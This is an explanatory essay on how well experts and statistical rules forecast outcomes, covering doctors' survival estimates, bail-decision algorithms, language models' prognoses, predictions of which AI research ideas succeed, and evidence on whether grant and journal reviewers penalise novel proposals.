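These averages are nearly perfect, but averages can hide errors that cancel out. The doctors' Brier score for survival to 60 days was 0.183. Giving every patient the same 43.2% chance would have produced a score of about 0.245, so the doctors' score was a quarter lower, a moderate improvement. Stone and colleagues report an improvement of 58%, but that figure matches a comparison with predicting certain death for every patient.

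The same clinicians did less well when they had to say whether a patient would live for days, weeks or months. The doctor and nurse's agreed answer was right 62% of the time. Random guessing would have been right 33% of the time, and always answering "months" 45%. The clinicians were too optimistic in 503 of the 697 cases they got wrong.

The doctors' probabilities could be well calibrated while their time estimates were too optimistic, because choosing the likeliest outcome for each patient can undercount deaths across the group. Suppose ten patients each have a 30% chance of dying this week. About three will die, yet "longer than a week" is the best single answer for all ten. The doctors' probabilities implied that about 308 patients would die within a week, and 251 did. When the doctors had to choose a time range for each patient, they put only 122 in the shortest one. They were right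 about 94 of those, or 77%, but missed most of the deaths.

Asking a doctor for a single answer therefore loses some of what the doctor knows. This can't explain all the optimism in Chicago, where the typical prediction was three times too long, but it does make "how long?" a poor question for identifying every patient who may die soon.

Another good format is to ask about a group of similar patients. In *Disarming the guarded prognosis*, Stockler, Tattersall and colleagues (2005) asked oncologists to consider patients like the one in front of them and estimate how long 90%, 50% and 10% would live. These estimates were well calibrated for 102 newly referred patients with incurable cancer. Thinking about similar patients directs a doctor's attention to the base rate. However, no comparison group of oncologists answered the ordinary question, so these doctors might have been unusually good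 anyway.

### The surprise question

To find patients who may need palliative care, which aims at comfort and quality of life, many doctors use a simpler test. They ask themselves, "Would I be surprised if this patient died within the next year?" *The Surprise Question and clinician-predicted prognosis* (Gupta, Burgess and colleagues, 2024) combined results from 56 groups totalling 68,829 patients. Doctors had answered "no", meaning they would not be surprised, for 69% of the patients who went on to die.

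Doctors also flagged many people who survived. *Timely community palliative and end-of-life care* cites a review by Downar and colleagues in which only 37% of the flagged patients died within the period. A doctor can answer "no" while still expecting the patient to live, because a death with a 30% chance wouldn't surprise most people. So these results don't necessarily show that doctors are too pessimistic, and their estimates of survival time are usually too optimistic. The question works as a screening test with a low threshold, and a hospital that treats a "no" as a prediction of death will be wrong about most of those patients.

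The threshold also differs between specialties. In *The ‘Surprise’ Question in Haemato-Oncology*, among patients who died within a year, doctors had flagged only 12 of the 53 with blood diseases, compared with 30 of the 52 with other cancers. Overall, they flagged 81 of 672 patients, and 52% of those died within the year. Of the patients they didn't flag, 89% survived, but so did 84% of all patients. By the calculation used earlier for approvals, a flag multiplied the odds of death by nearly six.

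### Why fixed rules predict better

A fixed rule always gives the same prediction for the same facts. A doctor may treat weight loss as very important on Monday and hardly important on Thursday, and this inconsistency makes predictions worse even if the doctor gives each factor the right importance on average.

The rule's weights also come from recorded outcomes, often for many more cases than one doctor sees. Doctors in the Chicago study had cared for a median of five patients with the same diagnosis in the previous year, which is very little feedback for learning how much each symptom matters.

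A rule fitted to outcomes also gets its base rate from them, whereas doctors may have the wrong base rate in mind. In *Physicians’ clinical prediction of survival in head and neck cancer patients*, 59% of the predictions overestimated survival and 18% were accurate. Median survival was three months, and the researchers suggest that doctors relied partly on an earlier report of a five-month average in a group with fewer severe additional illnesses.

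Consistency can improve predictions even without any data on outcomes. Suppose a doctor rates the prospects of several hundred patients, and a statistician fits a formula that predicts those ratings from the patients' records. The formula reflects only how much importance this doctor tends to give to age, weight loss and other factors. It can still predict survival better than the doctor, because it leaves out the random variation in the doctor's judgments.

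The size of the gain is easy to calculate. Each rating is the formula's prediction plus a remainder. If the remainder has nothing to do with survival, then

doctor's accuracy = formula's accuracy × consistency,

where accuracy is the correlation with survival and consistency is the correlation between the doctor's ratings and the formula's. If the doctor's accuracy is 0.4 and consistency is 0.8, the formula's accuracy is 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.5. It accounts for 25% of the variation in survival instead of 16%.

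The assumption about the remainder is crucial. If the doctor noticed something important that isn't in the records, the remainder contains knowledge as well as noise, and the formula leaves out both. A model of a judge beats the judge only when removing the noise helps more than losing the knowledge hurts.

### Bail judges and the missing outcomes

Bail hearings provide a large test. After an arrest, an American judge decides whether the defendant will wait for trial at home or in jail. The judge is supposed to base this decision on a prediction of whether the defendant, if released, would miss court or commit a new crime. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) trained an algorithm to make this prediction from New York City court records and compared its choices with the judges'.

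Selective labels make the comparison difficult, because nobody knows what a jailed defendant would have done if released. One could estimate this from released defendants with the same charge and criminal record, but the judge may have jailed this one for a reason that isn't in the file, such as a threat made in court. The jailed defendant would then be more dangerous than the released ones, and the algorithm would look better than it is.

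Kleinberg and colleagues relied on two facts: some judges are more lenient than others, and defendants are assigned to judges more or less by chance. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants and a strict one releases 80. Because of the chance assignment, the two groups of 100 are alike on average. The researchers know what happened with all 90 people the lenient judge released, so they can let the algorithm choose ten of them to jail and count the crimes committed by the other 80, without guessing what any jailed person would have done. If 12 of those 80 committed crimes, compared with 16 of the 80 released by the strict judge, the algorithm chose better.

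This method can test decisions to jail more people than the lenient judge did, but not decisions to release someone whom even that judge jailed. So to simulate a complete policy, the researchers had to estimate outcomes for jailed defendants. In one simulation, the algorithm reduced crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or jailed up to 41.9% fewer people without increasing crime. The comparison between judges is good evidence that the algorithm would help, but the exact percentages are less certain.

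Judges may also care about things the algorithm doesn't predict. For instance, an algorithm could be excellent at predicting missed court dates yet release more violent people. Kleinberg and colleagues checked for this and found that violent crime also fell in their simulations, and that the algorithm could achieve its gains while reducing racial disparities.

They also built a model to predict the judges' own decisions. Releasing the defendants it rated most likely to be released led to less crime than the judges' actual choices. So the judges' departures from their usual policy were on balance noise, even though seeing the defendants gave the judges information the model lacked.

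Researchers have since developed other ways to deal with the missing outcomes. According to *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023), some fill in outcomes using the consistency between decision-makers, and others study settings where an organization can deliberately approve some cases to learn from them. When judges may have seen facts that aren't on record, the methods in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) give a range of possible values instead of a single figure. The range may be wide, but a single figure would be justified only if the judges had seen nothing else.

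The hospice studies mostly avoid this problem because a date of death is recorded whatever the doctor predicted. Accuracy is harder to judge in intensive care, where a doctor who expects a patient to die may stop treatment, so that the prediction contributes to the death.

### Language models

Language models can now make a prognosis from a patient's records without anyone fitting a rule. Recent studies have mostly compared the models with medical scoring systems or with one another, so they provide little evidence on whether the models predict better than doctors.

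*Applications of generative artificial intelligence in outcome prediction in intensive care medicine*, a review from August 2025, describes a test of GPT-4 on Swiss patients after cardiac arrest. GPT-4's pairwise accuracy was 85%, compared with 83% for standard clinical scores. In another study, GPT-4 Turbo's predictions of how long patients would stay in intensive care were off by an average of 1.1 days, the same as a baseline that ignored differences between patients. The reviewers note that this study would have been more useful if it had compared the predictions with a doctor's decision.

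*Comparing the performance of radiomics, nomograms, machine learning, and large language models*, published in January 2026, used data from 599 patients with severe pneumonia to test predictions of death within 28 days. ChatGPT had a pairwise accuracy of 78%, and Gemini and Claude had 75%. The test set had only about 120 patients, so the differences between the models may be due to chance.

Language models also lack one of the main advantages of a fixed rule, which is that the same facts always produce the same prediction. *Prompt-Sensitive Decision Behavior of Large Language Models*, from July 2026, compared language models with a model trained on outcomes, using identical facts about intensive care patients with bleeding in the brain. The language models separated patients who died from those who survived moderately well, but the wording of the request affected which facts the models emphasized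 and which patients they classified as likely to die. Before a hospital could treat such a model as a rule, it would have to use the same wording every time and check the model's probabilities against its own patients' outcomes.

### What clinicians can add

Meehl himself described the best-known example of when to overrule a formula. Suppose a formula based on years of records predicts that a professor will almost certainly go to the cinema on Friday. Someone who knows that he broke his leg on Thursday should ignore the formula. Broken legs are too rare for the records to show how much they affect his plans, but this one obviously makes him much less likely to go.

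Overruling a statistical rule helps only if people can tell a decisive fact, or "broken leg", from an ordinary detail. Suppose a rule's yes-or-no predictions are right in 70 cases out of 100, and in five of the other 30 the doctor knows a decisive fact. If she overrules the rule only in those five, accuracy rises to 75%. If she also overrules it in 20 ordinary cases, she turns about 15 right answers into wrong ones and corrects about five, so accuracy falls to about 66%. American bail judges who receive an algorithm's recommendation frequently overrule it, and the result for the model of judges suggests that many of the details that sway them are ordinary.

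Rules can also fail when the population changes. A formula fitted to the head and neck cancer patients who lived for five months on average would have overestimated how long the later group would live, just as the doctors did. A doctor might notice that her new patients are sicker, but the formula would stay wrong until somebody refitted it. The advantage of rules is therefore most certain where researchers have recently tested them on similar cases.

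Diagnosis is another exception. In the few studies that directly compared diagnostic rules with doctors, the rules were rarely better. Often one missed more cases of the disease while the other suspected it in more healthy people, in which case the better method depends on which mistake does more harm.

Most rules also need clinicians to collect the information. A formula may give points for how much of the day a patient spends in bed, or for a swelling that only an examination would reveal. A clinician who is good at collecting this information isn't necessarily good at combining it. Grove and colleagues found that professionals did worse relative to rules when the information included interviews.

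Doctors can use a formula alongside their own judgment. White and colleagues describe two studies of palliative care doctors by the same research team. The correlation between predicted and actual survival was 0.62 in the study where doctors relied on their own judgment and 0.74 in the one where they also used a prognostic tool. The predictions therefore accounted for 38% of the variation in survival in the first study and 55% in the second, though differences between the two groups of patients may explain part of the gain.

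## Can researchers tell which research ideas will work?

Researchers have to judge a new idea by the results of ideas that are only roughly similar, whereas a doctor estimating how long a patient will live can learn from many earlier patients with the same disease. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) tested how well AI researchers can predict which of two ideas will work better.

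### Picking the better of two methods

Wen and colleagues collected pairs of competing methods from conference papers. A pair might be two ways of tricking a chatbot into answering dangerous questions, and the task is to predict which succeeds more often. Both methods in a pair came from the same paper, to avoid comparing results that different teams got under different conditions. The winner was whichever method did better on most of the paper's benchmarks (standard tests). Language models wrote a detailed description of each method, leaving out the results.

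The human test used 25 specialists in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with text. Five specialists judged the pairs in each of five topics, and about two thirds of the 25 had published on their topic. They spent nine minutes on a typical pair. By majority vote, the panels were right on 22 of 45 pairs (48.9%), about what you'd expect from tossing a coin.

The test had only 45 pairs, so the 95% confidence interval for the panels' accuracy is wide, from about 35% to 63%. The panels may have had some skill that the test was too small to detect, but it's very unlikely that they could pick the winner three quarters of the time on pairs like these.

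The panels should have had an advantage over individuals. In DellaVigna and Pope's key-pressing study, the average forecast of five experts was much more accurate than a single expert's. But a vote can only draw on what the voters know, and these voters hardly agreed with each other. Their individual answers matched their panel's majority 75.1% of the time, which Wen and colleagues point out is about as often as conference reviewers agree. But five people tossing coins would match their own majority 69% of the time, because each person's answer is part of the vote.

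Wen and colleagues also calculated what they call a ceiling for human performance by taking the most accurate specialist in each topic, as measured on these same pairs. These specialists were right 60.0% of the time. Chance alone could explain that score, so it isn't evidence that some researchers can do the task. There were about nine pairs per topic, and on nine pairs the best of five people guessing by coin toss would be right about 69% of the time on average. Finding out whether the best specialists were skilled or lucky would require testing them again on new pairs.

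The 45 pairs seem to have been harder than average, at least for a language model that Wen and colleagues trained for the task. The model was right on 64.4% of the 45 and 77% of the full test set of 1,585 pairs. The paper's introduction describes the 45 as a challenging subset, but its description of the method mentions only sampling 6 to 12 pairs from each topic. If Wen and colleagues chose the pairs for difficulty, specialists would probably do better on ordinary ones.

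The pairs also came from published papers, which rarely describe ideas that failed so badly that researchers abandoned them. The half-formed ideas a researcher chooses between probably include some hopeless ones, which may be easier to recognize. This is the selective labels problem again, so nobody knows how well the specialists would judge the ideas that researchers start with.

### Do the descriptions contain the answer?

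The specialists may have done badly because nobody could predict these results from a description, or because they missed something useful in the descriptions. The trained model's results support the second explanation. Wen and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 6,000 earlier pairs and gave it a search tool that found and summarized older papers. Each test pair included at least one idea published after the model's training data ended, so the model couldn't have memorized the comparison.

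On the 45 pairs, the model got 29 right and the panels got 22, which is weak evidence that the model is better than specialists. If the two made unrelated mistakes, a gap this large would appear about one time in five even between equally good judges. The 77% on all 1,585 pairs is much more reliable, and it shows that descriptions of untested ideas contain a good deal of information about which one will do better.

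Models without this special training may also have had some skill, although Wen and colleagues say these models did no better than guessing. GPT-4.1, for instance, scored 51.9%. The researchers asked the models about each pair twice, swapping the order of the ideas, and counted an answer as correct only if the model picked the winner both times. A model that guessed independently each time would score 25% under this rule. The specialists saw each pair once, so the comparison with them is slightly unfair to the trained model.

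In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) used the same strict rule on a larger collection of 11,488 pairs, taken from public rankings of NLP methods. They trained a small model on most of the pairs and tested it on the rest. It scored 77.1%, while GPT-5, without special training, scored 61.1%. The small model was right on 71% of the pairs with the closest results and about 85% of the others. Real skill would be expected to produce this pattern, since larger differences in performance should be easier to foresee.

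The model may have scored 77.1% partly from memory, because the collection includes older ideas whose results were public before its developers trained it. Mule and colleagues made another test set from results reported since 2024 in other fields, such as speech synthesis and predicting the properties of molecules. The same model scored only 46% on that set, about the same as GPT-5. Its score may have fallen because the fields were unfamiliar, or because it no longer remembered any answers. On Wen and colleagues' test set, which was designed to rule out memory, the best version of the small model scored 67.5%. It had learned something real about which methods work, though less than one would infer from the 77.1%.

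Neuroscientists have done better than the NLP specialists at a task that sounds similar. The Decoder's *LLMs can outperform neuroscientists at predicting research outcomes* reports that 171 neuroscientists were right 63.4% of the time and language models 81.4%. Wen and colleagues describe the test as comparing the real summary of a published study with a copy that has altered results but the same background and methods. Researchers usually write the background after they know the results, to lead up to them, so a judge may be able to identify the real summary partly by noticing which results fit the background. People judging proposals don't have that clue. Natural scientists were right only about 20% of the time when Sehwag and colleagues asked them to predict results, often without any options to choose from.

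### When the more mathematical idea loses

Wen and colleagues suspected that the NLP specialists may have misjudged some ideas because people prefer ideas that look sophisticated. They picked out pairs in which the more mathematically complex idea was the worse one. They report that the specialists often chose the more complex idea in these pairs, while the trained model did not.

This evidence is suggestive but thin. The specialists judged only 45 pairs, and the test can include only some of those. The selection also guarantees that anybody who gives weight to mathematics will score badly. Suppose the more mathematical method wins in 60 of every 100 pairs. A judge who always picks it is right 60% of the time, comfortably more often than these panels, but is wrong about all 40 pairs that a test like this would include.

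To tell whether mathematics is a misleading cue or just an imperfect one, we also need to know how often judges are right when the more mathematical idea wins. On the full test set, Wen and colleagues' model was right 79.7% of the time when the winner relied more on advanced mathematics and 73.8% when the winner relied on it less. So the model also leaned slightly towards mathematics, but it still picked the winner in most of the exceptions. The specialists were right about half the time overall, so if they did worse than chance when the more mathematical idea lost, they must have done at least as well as chance on the other pairs.

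Other superficial features didn't affect the model much either. It chose ideas with longer descriptions slightly more often, and its accuracy held up when Wen and colleagues added the names of famous laboratories to the descriptions of losing ideas. They didn't run this test on the specialists, whom the names might have influenced more.

### Ideas before and after the work

Choosing between two published methods is an artificial task, since research groups more often have to decide whether to spend months on a written proposal. Two linked studies at Stanford followed a set of proposals from first reading to finished project.

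The first study, *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024), asked 49 NLP researchers to write one proposal each and had a system based on the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet write others on the same topics. All the ideas were for new ways of prompting language models, which take few resources to test. To keep writing style from swaying reviewers, Si, Yang and Hashimoto used a language model to rewrite every proposal in the same style, and one of them checked that the human proposals kept their content. In a small trial, experts who tried to tell the rewritten human and AI proposals apart were right half the time.

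Seventy-nine researchers then wrote 298 reviews without knowing where the ideas came from. They rated the model's ideas significantly more novel than the experts' and perhaps slightly less feasible.

The second study, *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025), tested whether they were right by recruiting 43 researchers to carry out the proposals. Each researcher chose a topic and received a random idea on it. Experts had written 19 of the ideas and the model 24. The researchers could adjust details of the experiments but not the method. Each ran the experiments and wrote a short paper, spending 103 hours on average. Then 58 reviewers, some of whom had also reviewed proposals in the first study, scored the results, again without knowing the source of each idea.

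The table gives the average scores out of 10. The correlations are between each idea's score as a proposal and its score as a finished project.

| Measure | Experts' ideas, before → after | Correlation | Model's ideas, before → after | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 → 4.9 | −0.08 | 5.8 → 4.7 | −0.02 |
| Excitement | 4.4 → 4.5 | 0.21 | 5.7 → 3.9 | −0.32 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 → 4.8 | 0.02 | 6.0 → 4.1 | 0.17 |
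| Overall | 4.6 → 4.0 | 0.16 | 5.4 → 3.4 | −0.09 |

Scores fell significantly more for the model's ideas than for the experts' ideas on all four measures. A laboratory that had funded the proposals with the best scores would have chosen mainly the model's ideas, which ended up scoring slightly lower than the experts'. That final difference could easily be due to chance. It is statistically significant if each of the 181 reviews counts as separate evidence, but four or five reviews of the same paper aren't really separate. The difference is no longer significant when each idea is given one average score.

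On average, the reviewers predicted an effectiveness of 4.8 for the experts' ideas, which matched the actual result. But the correlation between predicted and actual effectiveness was 0.02, so the reviewers had no bias overall but couldn't tell which of the experts' ideas would work better. For the model's ideas, they had a large bias as well.

With so few ideas, the correlations are very imprecise. The correlation for the effectiveness of the model's ideas has a 95% interval of about −0.25 to 0.54. Noise in the scores also lowers the correlations. If half the variation in each set of scores came from which reviewers an idea was assigned, even reviewers with perfect foresight would produce a correlation of only 0.5. So the study makes strong foresight unlikely, but it can't show that reviewers are unable to predict anything from proposals.

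Careless work by the researchers who carried out the ideas is unlikely to explain the poor results of the model's ideas. They spent an average of 94 hours on each model idea and 113 on each expert idea, but reviewers rated the quality of the code and its faithfulness to the original proposal almost identically for both groups. To save money, the researchers replaced the studies with human participants proposed in six of the model's ideas with automatic tests. For one of these ideas, about adapting answers to different cultures, a reviewer of the proposal had praised the plan to consult native speakers, and a reviewer of the finished paper complained that nobody had checked the results by hand. Removing all six ideas from the analysis did not change the conclusions.

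### What reviewers overlooked

Reviewers of the proposals often rated how good an idea would be if it worked. One wrote that "this is pretty hard to predict" and that the method might fail completely, but said the paper would deserve a place at any conference if the experiments succeeded. A funder also needs to know how likely the idea is to work. An idea with a 10% chance of producing an excellent paper isn't an excellent idea unless little is lost if it fails, but a reviewer who assumes success will prefer it to a modest idea that nearly always works.

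Si and colleagues found that almost every reviewer considered the results once there were any, and that scores often depended heavily on them. One of the model's ideas, an elaborate scheme to make chatbots more empathetic, worked little better than simply asking the chatbot to be empathetic. Reviewers who saw results also complained that experiments compared a new method only with weak alternatives, that a method used too much computing power, or that it would probably not work on other tasks. Reviewers of the proposals had almost entirely missed these kinds of problems, although a careful reader could have found some of them in the experiment plan.

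The way the system chose its ideas may explain why the model's proposals were so much more overrated than the experts'. The system wrote 4,000 ideas on each topic, removed near-duplicates, and held a tournament among the roughly 5% that were left. The judge was a language model that Si and colleagues had chosen because it could tell accepted conference papers from rejected ones 71.4% of the time. For a second group of AI ideas, one of the researchers picked the winners instead. Either way, the winners were the few ideas out of hundreds that looked best on paper, and this kind of selection favors ideas that look better than they are. The experts wrote one idea each, and their ideas went through no comparable filter.

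Claude 3.5 Sonnet is an old model, so these results are weak evidence of how good AI research ideas are now. Newer models' ideas still differ recognizably from those in published papers. In *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026) found that 47% to 64% of the newer models' ideas were attempts to connect separate lines of work, compared with 12% of ideas in published papers. They didn't test whether such ideas succeed less often.

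Wen and colleagues tested their trained model on the Stanford projects, which were mostly unpublished. The model predicted whether the new method would beat the standard one for 33 ideas, and it got 21 right (63.6%). The 95% interval runs from 47% to 78%, so the model may have detected something in the proposals that the reviewers missed, or it may have been guessing.

### Do grant scores predict output?

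Funding agencies have followed far more projects than any experiment could. Li and Agha (2015), in *Big Names or Big Ideas*, studied grants from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of medical research in the United States. Projects with better review scores produced more papers, citations and patents. This remained true after adjustment for the applicants' institutions and previous publications, so the scores contained information that a funder couldn't have found in a CV.

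A year later, Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016) drew a much more pessimistic conclusion from the same data in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*. They kept only the projects with better scores, because the NIH had become more selective and projects with middling scores now had little chance of a grant. Among the remaining projects, the scores hardly distinguished productive ones from unproductive ones.

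Both results can be right. A correlation shrinks when everybody in the sample has a similar score, just as height predicts success at basketball much better among all adults than among professional players. Suppose review scores have a correlation of 0.3 with later output across all projects, and both follow bell curves. Among the top-scoring fifth of projects, the correlation would be only about 0.15. The scores would account for 2% of the variation in output instead of 9%, even though the reviewers' skill hadn't changed.

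Which correlation matters depends on the decision. An agency deciding whether to use reviewers at all should look at the correlation across all applications, including the hopeless ones. If it can fund only one in ten and has to choose between two excellent proposals, it should look at the weaker correlation among the top applications, where choosing by score is little better than guessing.

Both analyses include only funded projects, so neither covers the full range of scores. Rejected proposals mostly have lower scores, and leaving them out probably makes reviewers look less accurate than they are. It also hides any major discovery whose proposal a panel turned down.

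### Two committees for the same paper

Conference reviewers have an easier task than grant panels because they can read the finished work. In 2014 and again in 2021, NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, measured how consistent its reviewers were by having two committees independently judge the same sample of submissions.

Wen and colleagues put the rate of agreement between committees in 2021 at 75.8%. Because conferences reject most submissions, two committees will often agree by chance. Suppose each committee accepts 25 papers out of 100. If both chose at random, they would still agree on 62.5% of the papers. At 75.8% agreement, they disagree about 24 papers, so each committee rejects about 12 of the 25 papers that the other accepts, or nearly half.

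On the same assumption, the correlation between the two committees' decisions is about 0.35. If the committees differ only by chance, differences between the papers can explain at most about 35% of the variation in decisions, and the rest depends on which committee a paper happened to get. A single committee's decisions are therefore too noisy to predict any outcome very well, no matter how good its members' judgment is on average.

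Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, also tested the reviewers' accuracy by checking how often the 2014 submissions had been cited years later. Among accepted papers, review scores had no correlation with citations. Among rejected papers that later appeared elsewhere, those with higher scores tended to have more citations. Cortes and Lawrence concluded that the reviewers had been good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones. In the grant data, scores were also least useful near the top.

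Looking at accepted and rejected papers separately was sensible because acceptance itself affects citations. Thousands of people see a paper at a major conference, so accepted papers might collect more citations even if the committee had chosen them at random. But each group has a narrower range of scores than all the submissions together, which weakens any correlation.

Citations are a doubtful measure of success because researchers also cite papers for supplying a convenient dataset, being on a fashionable topic, or being wrong in an interesting way. Judged by citations, a reviewer who correctly recognized a careful paper on an unpopular question would look like a bad forecaster. Si and colleagues instead used reviewers' scores of the finished work, but these come from people with the same tastes as those who judged the proposals, which can make the forecasts look better than they are.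 Benchmark results are more objective than either, but a method can win on every benchmark in its paper and never be useful.

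## Do evaluators mark down novel proposals?

Many scientists think reviewers prefer familiar work. Raynard Kington, a former NIH director, said the system "probably provides disincentives to funding really transformative research". But low scores for novel proposals wouldn't prove that reviewers are biased against new ideas, because novel work may fail more often.

### Measuring novelty

Researchers usually treat a new idea as a new combination of old ones. Some count pairs of keywords that have never described the same article before, while others look for journals that rarely appear together in a reference list. Shibayama (2026) lists many other measures, including the appearance of new words and an AI model's assessment. Measures based on references are hard to apply to proposals, because proposal abstracts usually have no stable list of references. *How Proposal Novelty, Topical Diversity,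 and Theory-Practice Balance Shape Scholarly Outcomes* (2026), a study of education grants, instead compares the text of each proposal with earlier funded ones.

Researchers can also ask judges how novel an idea is, but the answers may depend on how much the judges like it. The reviewers in the Stanford study rated the language model's proposals as more novel than the experts' and also gave them higher overall scores. Perhaps they valued novelty, or perhaps people tend to call an idea novel when it excites them. Counting keywords avoids this problem, but it misses new ideas described in old terms and counts any odd pairing of topics as novel.

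### A grant competition with random assignment

Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, studied the first round of a grant competition at an American medical school. Scientists submitted 150 short proposals for research on hormone-related diseases. The organizers gave each of 142 evaluators 15 randomly chosen proposals, with the applicants' names removed, and asked them to rate each one's impact from 1 to 10.

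A librarian labeled every proposal with standard medical keywords, about 12 on average. Twelve keywords make 66 pairs, and a proposal's novelty was the share of its pairs that had never appeared together in any article in a database of 21 million. After adjustment for topic, the author's record and features such as length, the most novel proposals scored an estimated 2.7 points lower than the least novel. Moderate novelty raised scores, and the penalty fell mainly on the most novel fifth.

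The size of this penalty is very uncertain. Without adjustments, the gap was only 0.25 points, about a tenth of the adjusted gap, and could easily be due to chance. Adjusting makes sense if, for example, the novel proposals came from stronger applicants, whose other merits hid the penalty. But the adjusted estimate uses only 689 scores, for at most 72 proposals, so the most novel fifth probably contained no more than about 15. The penalty needs to be confirmed in a larger study.

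The random assignment provides much better evidence about the effect of an evaluator's expertise. Boudreau and colleagues measured how close each evaluator's expertise was to a proposal by comparing the keywords of the evaluator's publications with those of the proposal. For the same proposal, the evaluators furthest from the topic gave scores about 0.9 points higher than the closest ones.

### Flaws and uncertainty

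Boudreau and colleagues suggest that experts close to a proposal's field are harsher because they notice more flaws. This plausibly explains the effect of expertise, but it can't explain a penalty for novelty. If knowing a field's problems lowers scores, proposals outside every field should score higher, because nobody knows their problems yet.

Evaluators may mark down novel proposals because they dislike uncertainty, as people often avoid options whose odds they don't know. However, evaluators who knew little about a topic were more generous, even though they were presumably less certain too. But being unsure whether an idea can work at all may feel different from being unsure because you work in another field. Boudreau and colleagues prefer a third explanation, that experts misread very new ideas by applying knowledge that doesn't fit those ideas.

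They also acknowledge that novel projects may produce worse results on average, in which case lower scores would be correct. They doubt that novel projects do worse, partly because evaluators' scores varied no more for novel proposals than for others, although novel projects should have more variable results. This isn't strong evidence, because evaluators can agree about an uncertain outcome. For example, they could all give a project a one in ten chance of working.

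### Bias or a correct discount?

Suppose a conventional project always produces 10 units of scientific value, while a novel one has a 10% chance of producing 80 and otherwise produces nothing. The novel project is worth 8 on average, so an evaluator who scores projects by average value should score it lower.

A funder may still want the novel projects. Ten conventional projects produce 10 units each, or 100 in total. Ten novel projects produce 80 in total on average, with a 65% chance that at least one produces 80 by itself. A funder who wants the most total value should choose the conventional projects, and one who wants a breakthrough should choose the novel ones. If a success were worth 150 units instead of 80, each novel project would be worth 15 on average, and marking it down would be a mistake for both funders.

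Researchers could detect a bias by comparing the results of novel and conventional proposals that received the same score. If evaluators discount novelty correctly, the two groups should produce the same value on average. If the novel projects produce more, their scores were too low. Boudreau and colleagues couldn't make this comparison because they didn't observe how the projects turned out. They also asked evaluators to rate "impact", which could mean the average result or the result if everything goes well.

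Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2017), in *Bias against Novelty in Science*, provide some evidence about the results of novel research. They searched 661,643 papers published in 2001 for pairs of journals that no earlier paper since 1980 had cited together. Only 11% of the papers contained such a pair. They called a paper highly novel if it ranked in the top 1% of its field for the number of new pairs and how unrelated the paired journals were.

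Over 15 years, highly novel papers received 16% more citations than comparable papers with no new pairs. Their odds of being among the most cited 1% in their field were 57% higher, or about 16 per 1,000 papers instead of 10. Their odds of being in the least cited tenth, rather than in the middle, were 15% higher. So novel papers were slightly riskier but did better on average. If funded projects followed the same pattern, evaluators would have no reason to mark novelty down.

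Projects may well be riskier than papers, though. A project that fails completely often produces no paper, so the worst results of novel research are missing from these data. If journals also hold novel papers to a higher standard, the ones they publish will be unusually good. Stephan and Franzoni (2023) describe a comparison by Azoulay and colleagues that is closer to the funding decision. It matched scientists funded by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private foundation, with similar scientists funded by the NIH. The institute's scientists used more novel keywords and produced both more hits and more flops. We would expect this if novel research is riskier, but it doesn't show which group produced more value per project.

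### Late recognition

Novel papers also take longer to become highly cited. Wang and colleagues found that highly novel papers were less likely than others to be in the top 1% by citations at first, but more likely from the fourth year after publication. They had 95% higher odds of being in the top 1% for citations from outside their own field, but no clear advantage within it.

One of their examples is a 2004 paper about a microscope that repeatedly photographs the surface of a block of tissue and shaves off a thin slice. The method lets researchers trace connections between brain cells. The paper cited 19 journals, which make 171 pairs, and nine of those pairs were new. It didn't reach the top 1% of biology papers until 2012. A reviewer who loved this paper would have looked wrong after two years of citations. Specialists in a paper's own field may also be poor judges of its value if most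 of its users work in other fields.

### Forecasting new circus acts

In the circus, researchers can find out much sooner whether a new idea is popular. In *Balancing on the Creative High-Wire*, Berg (2016) asked circus professionals to predict how well new acts would do with the public. They included 177 performers, 120 managers and 42 people who were both, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Who’s the Better Judge of a Good Idea*. Members of the public watched the acts on video, so they could judge even the acts that managers disliked.

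Circus performers predicted the success of other people's novel acts better than managers did, but they judged their own poorly. Quartz's *The best judge of your ideas isn’t your boss* reports that managers did no better than ordinary people with no circus background. Berg suggests that managers and the public both rely too heavily on what has succeeded before, while performers can imagine new ways to succeed because they spend time inventing acts. These forecasts are better evidence of error than low scores alone, because they can be compared with how the acts did. But the managers' low accuracy doesn't prove that they underrated the novel acts, since inconsistent guesses would also lower accuracy.

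Performers can also learn the wrong lessons from success. The Baker Retailing Center's *Funded Phd Research* reports that their advantage over managers was smaller if their own poor ideas had succeeded.

If the finding about circus performers also holds for scientists, grant applicants might judge each other's ideas better than a panel of senior researchers would. *Could distributed peer review better decide grant funding* (Benson Marshall, Butters and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial that compared the two methods. Applicants and panel members both prioritized originality, yet they chose different projects. This disagreement shows that reviewers who value originality don't necessarily see it in the same proposals, but it doesn't show which group chose better.

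### Journals that prefer novelty

Some of the strongest evidence against a general dislike of novelty comes from journals. Teplitskiy, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *Is novel research worth doing?*, analyzed about 27,000 manuscripts submitted to 47 physics journals and two leading biology journals, *Cell* and *Cell Reports*. The journals accepted 32% overall, and they accepted the most novel fifth 5.9 percentage points more often than the least novel fifth.

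Reviewers as a whole showed no clear preference for or against novelty, though those at the physics journals favored it. Editors favored novelty more than reviewers did. When reviewers were equally enthusiastic, editors accepted the most novel fifth of submissions 7 percentage points more often than the least novel fifth. At *Cell*, the difference was 18 points.

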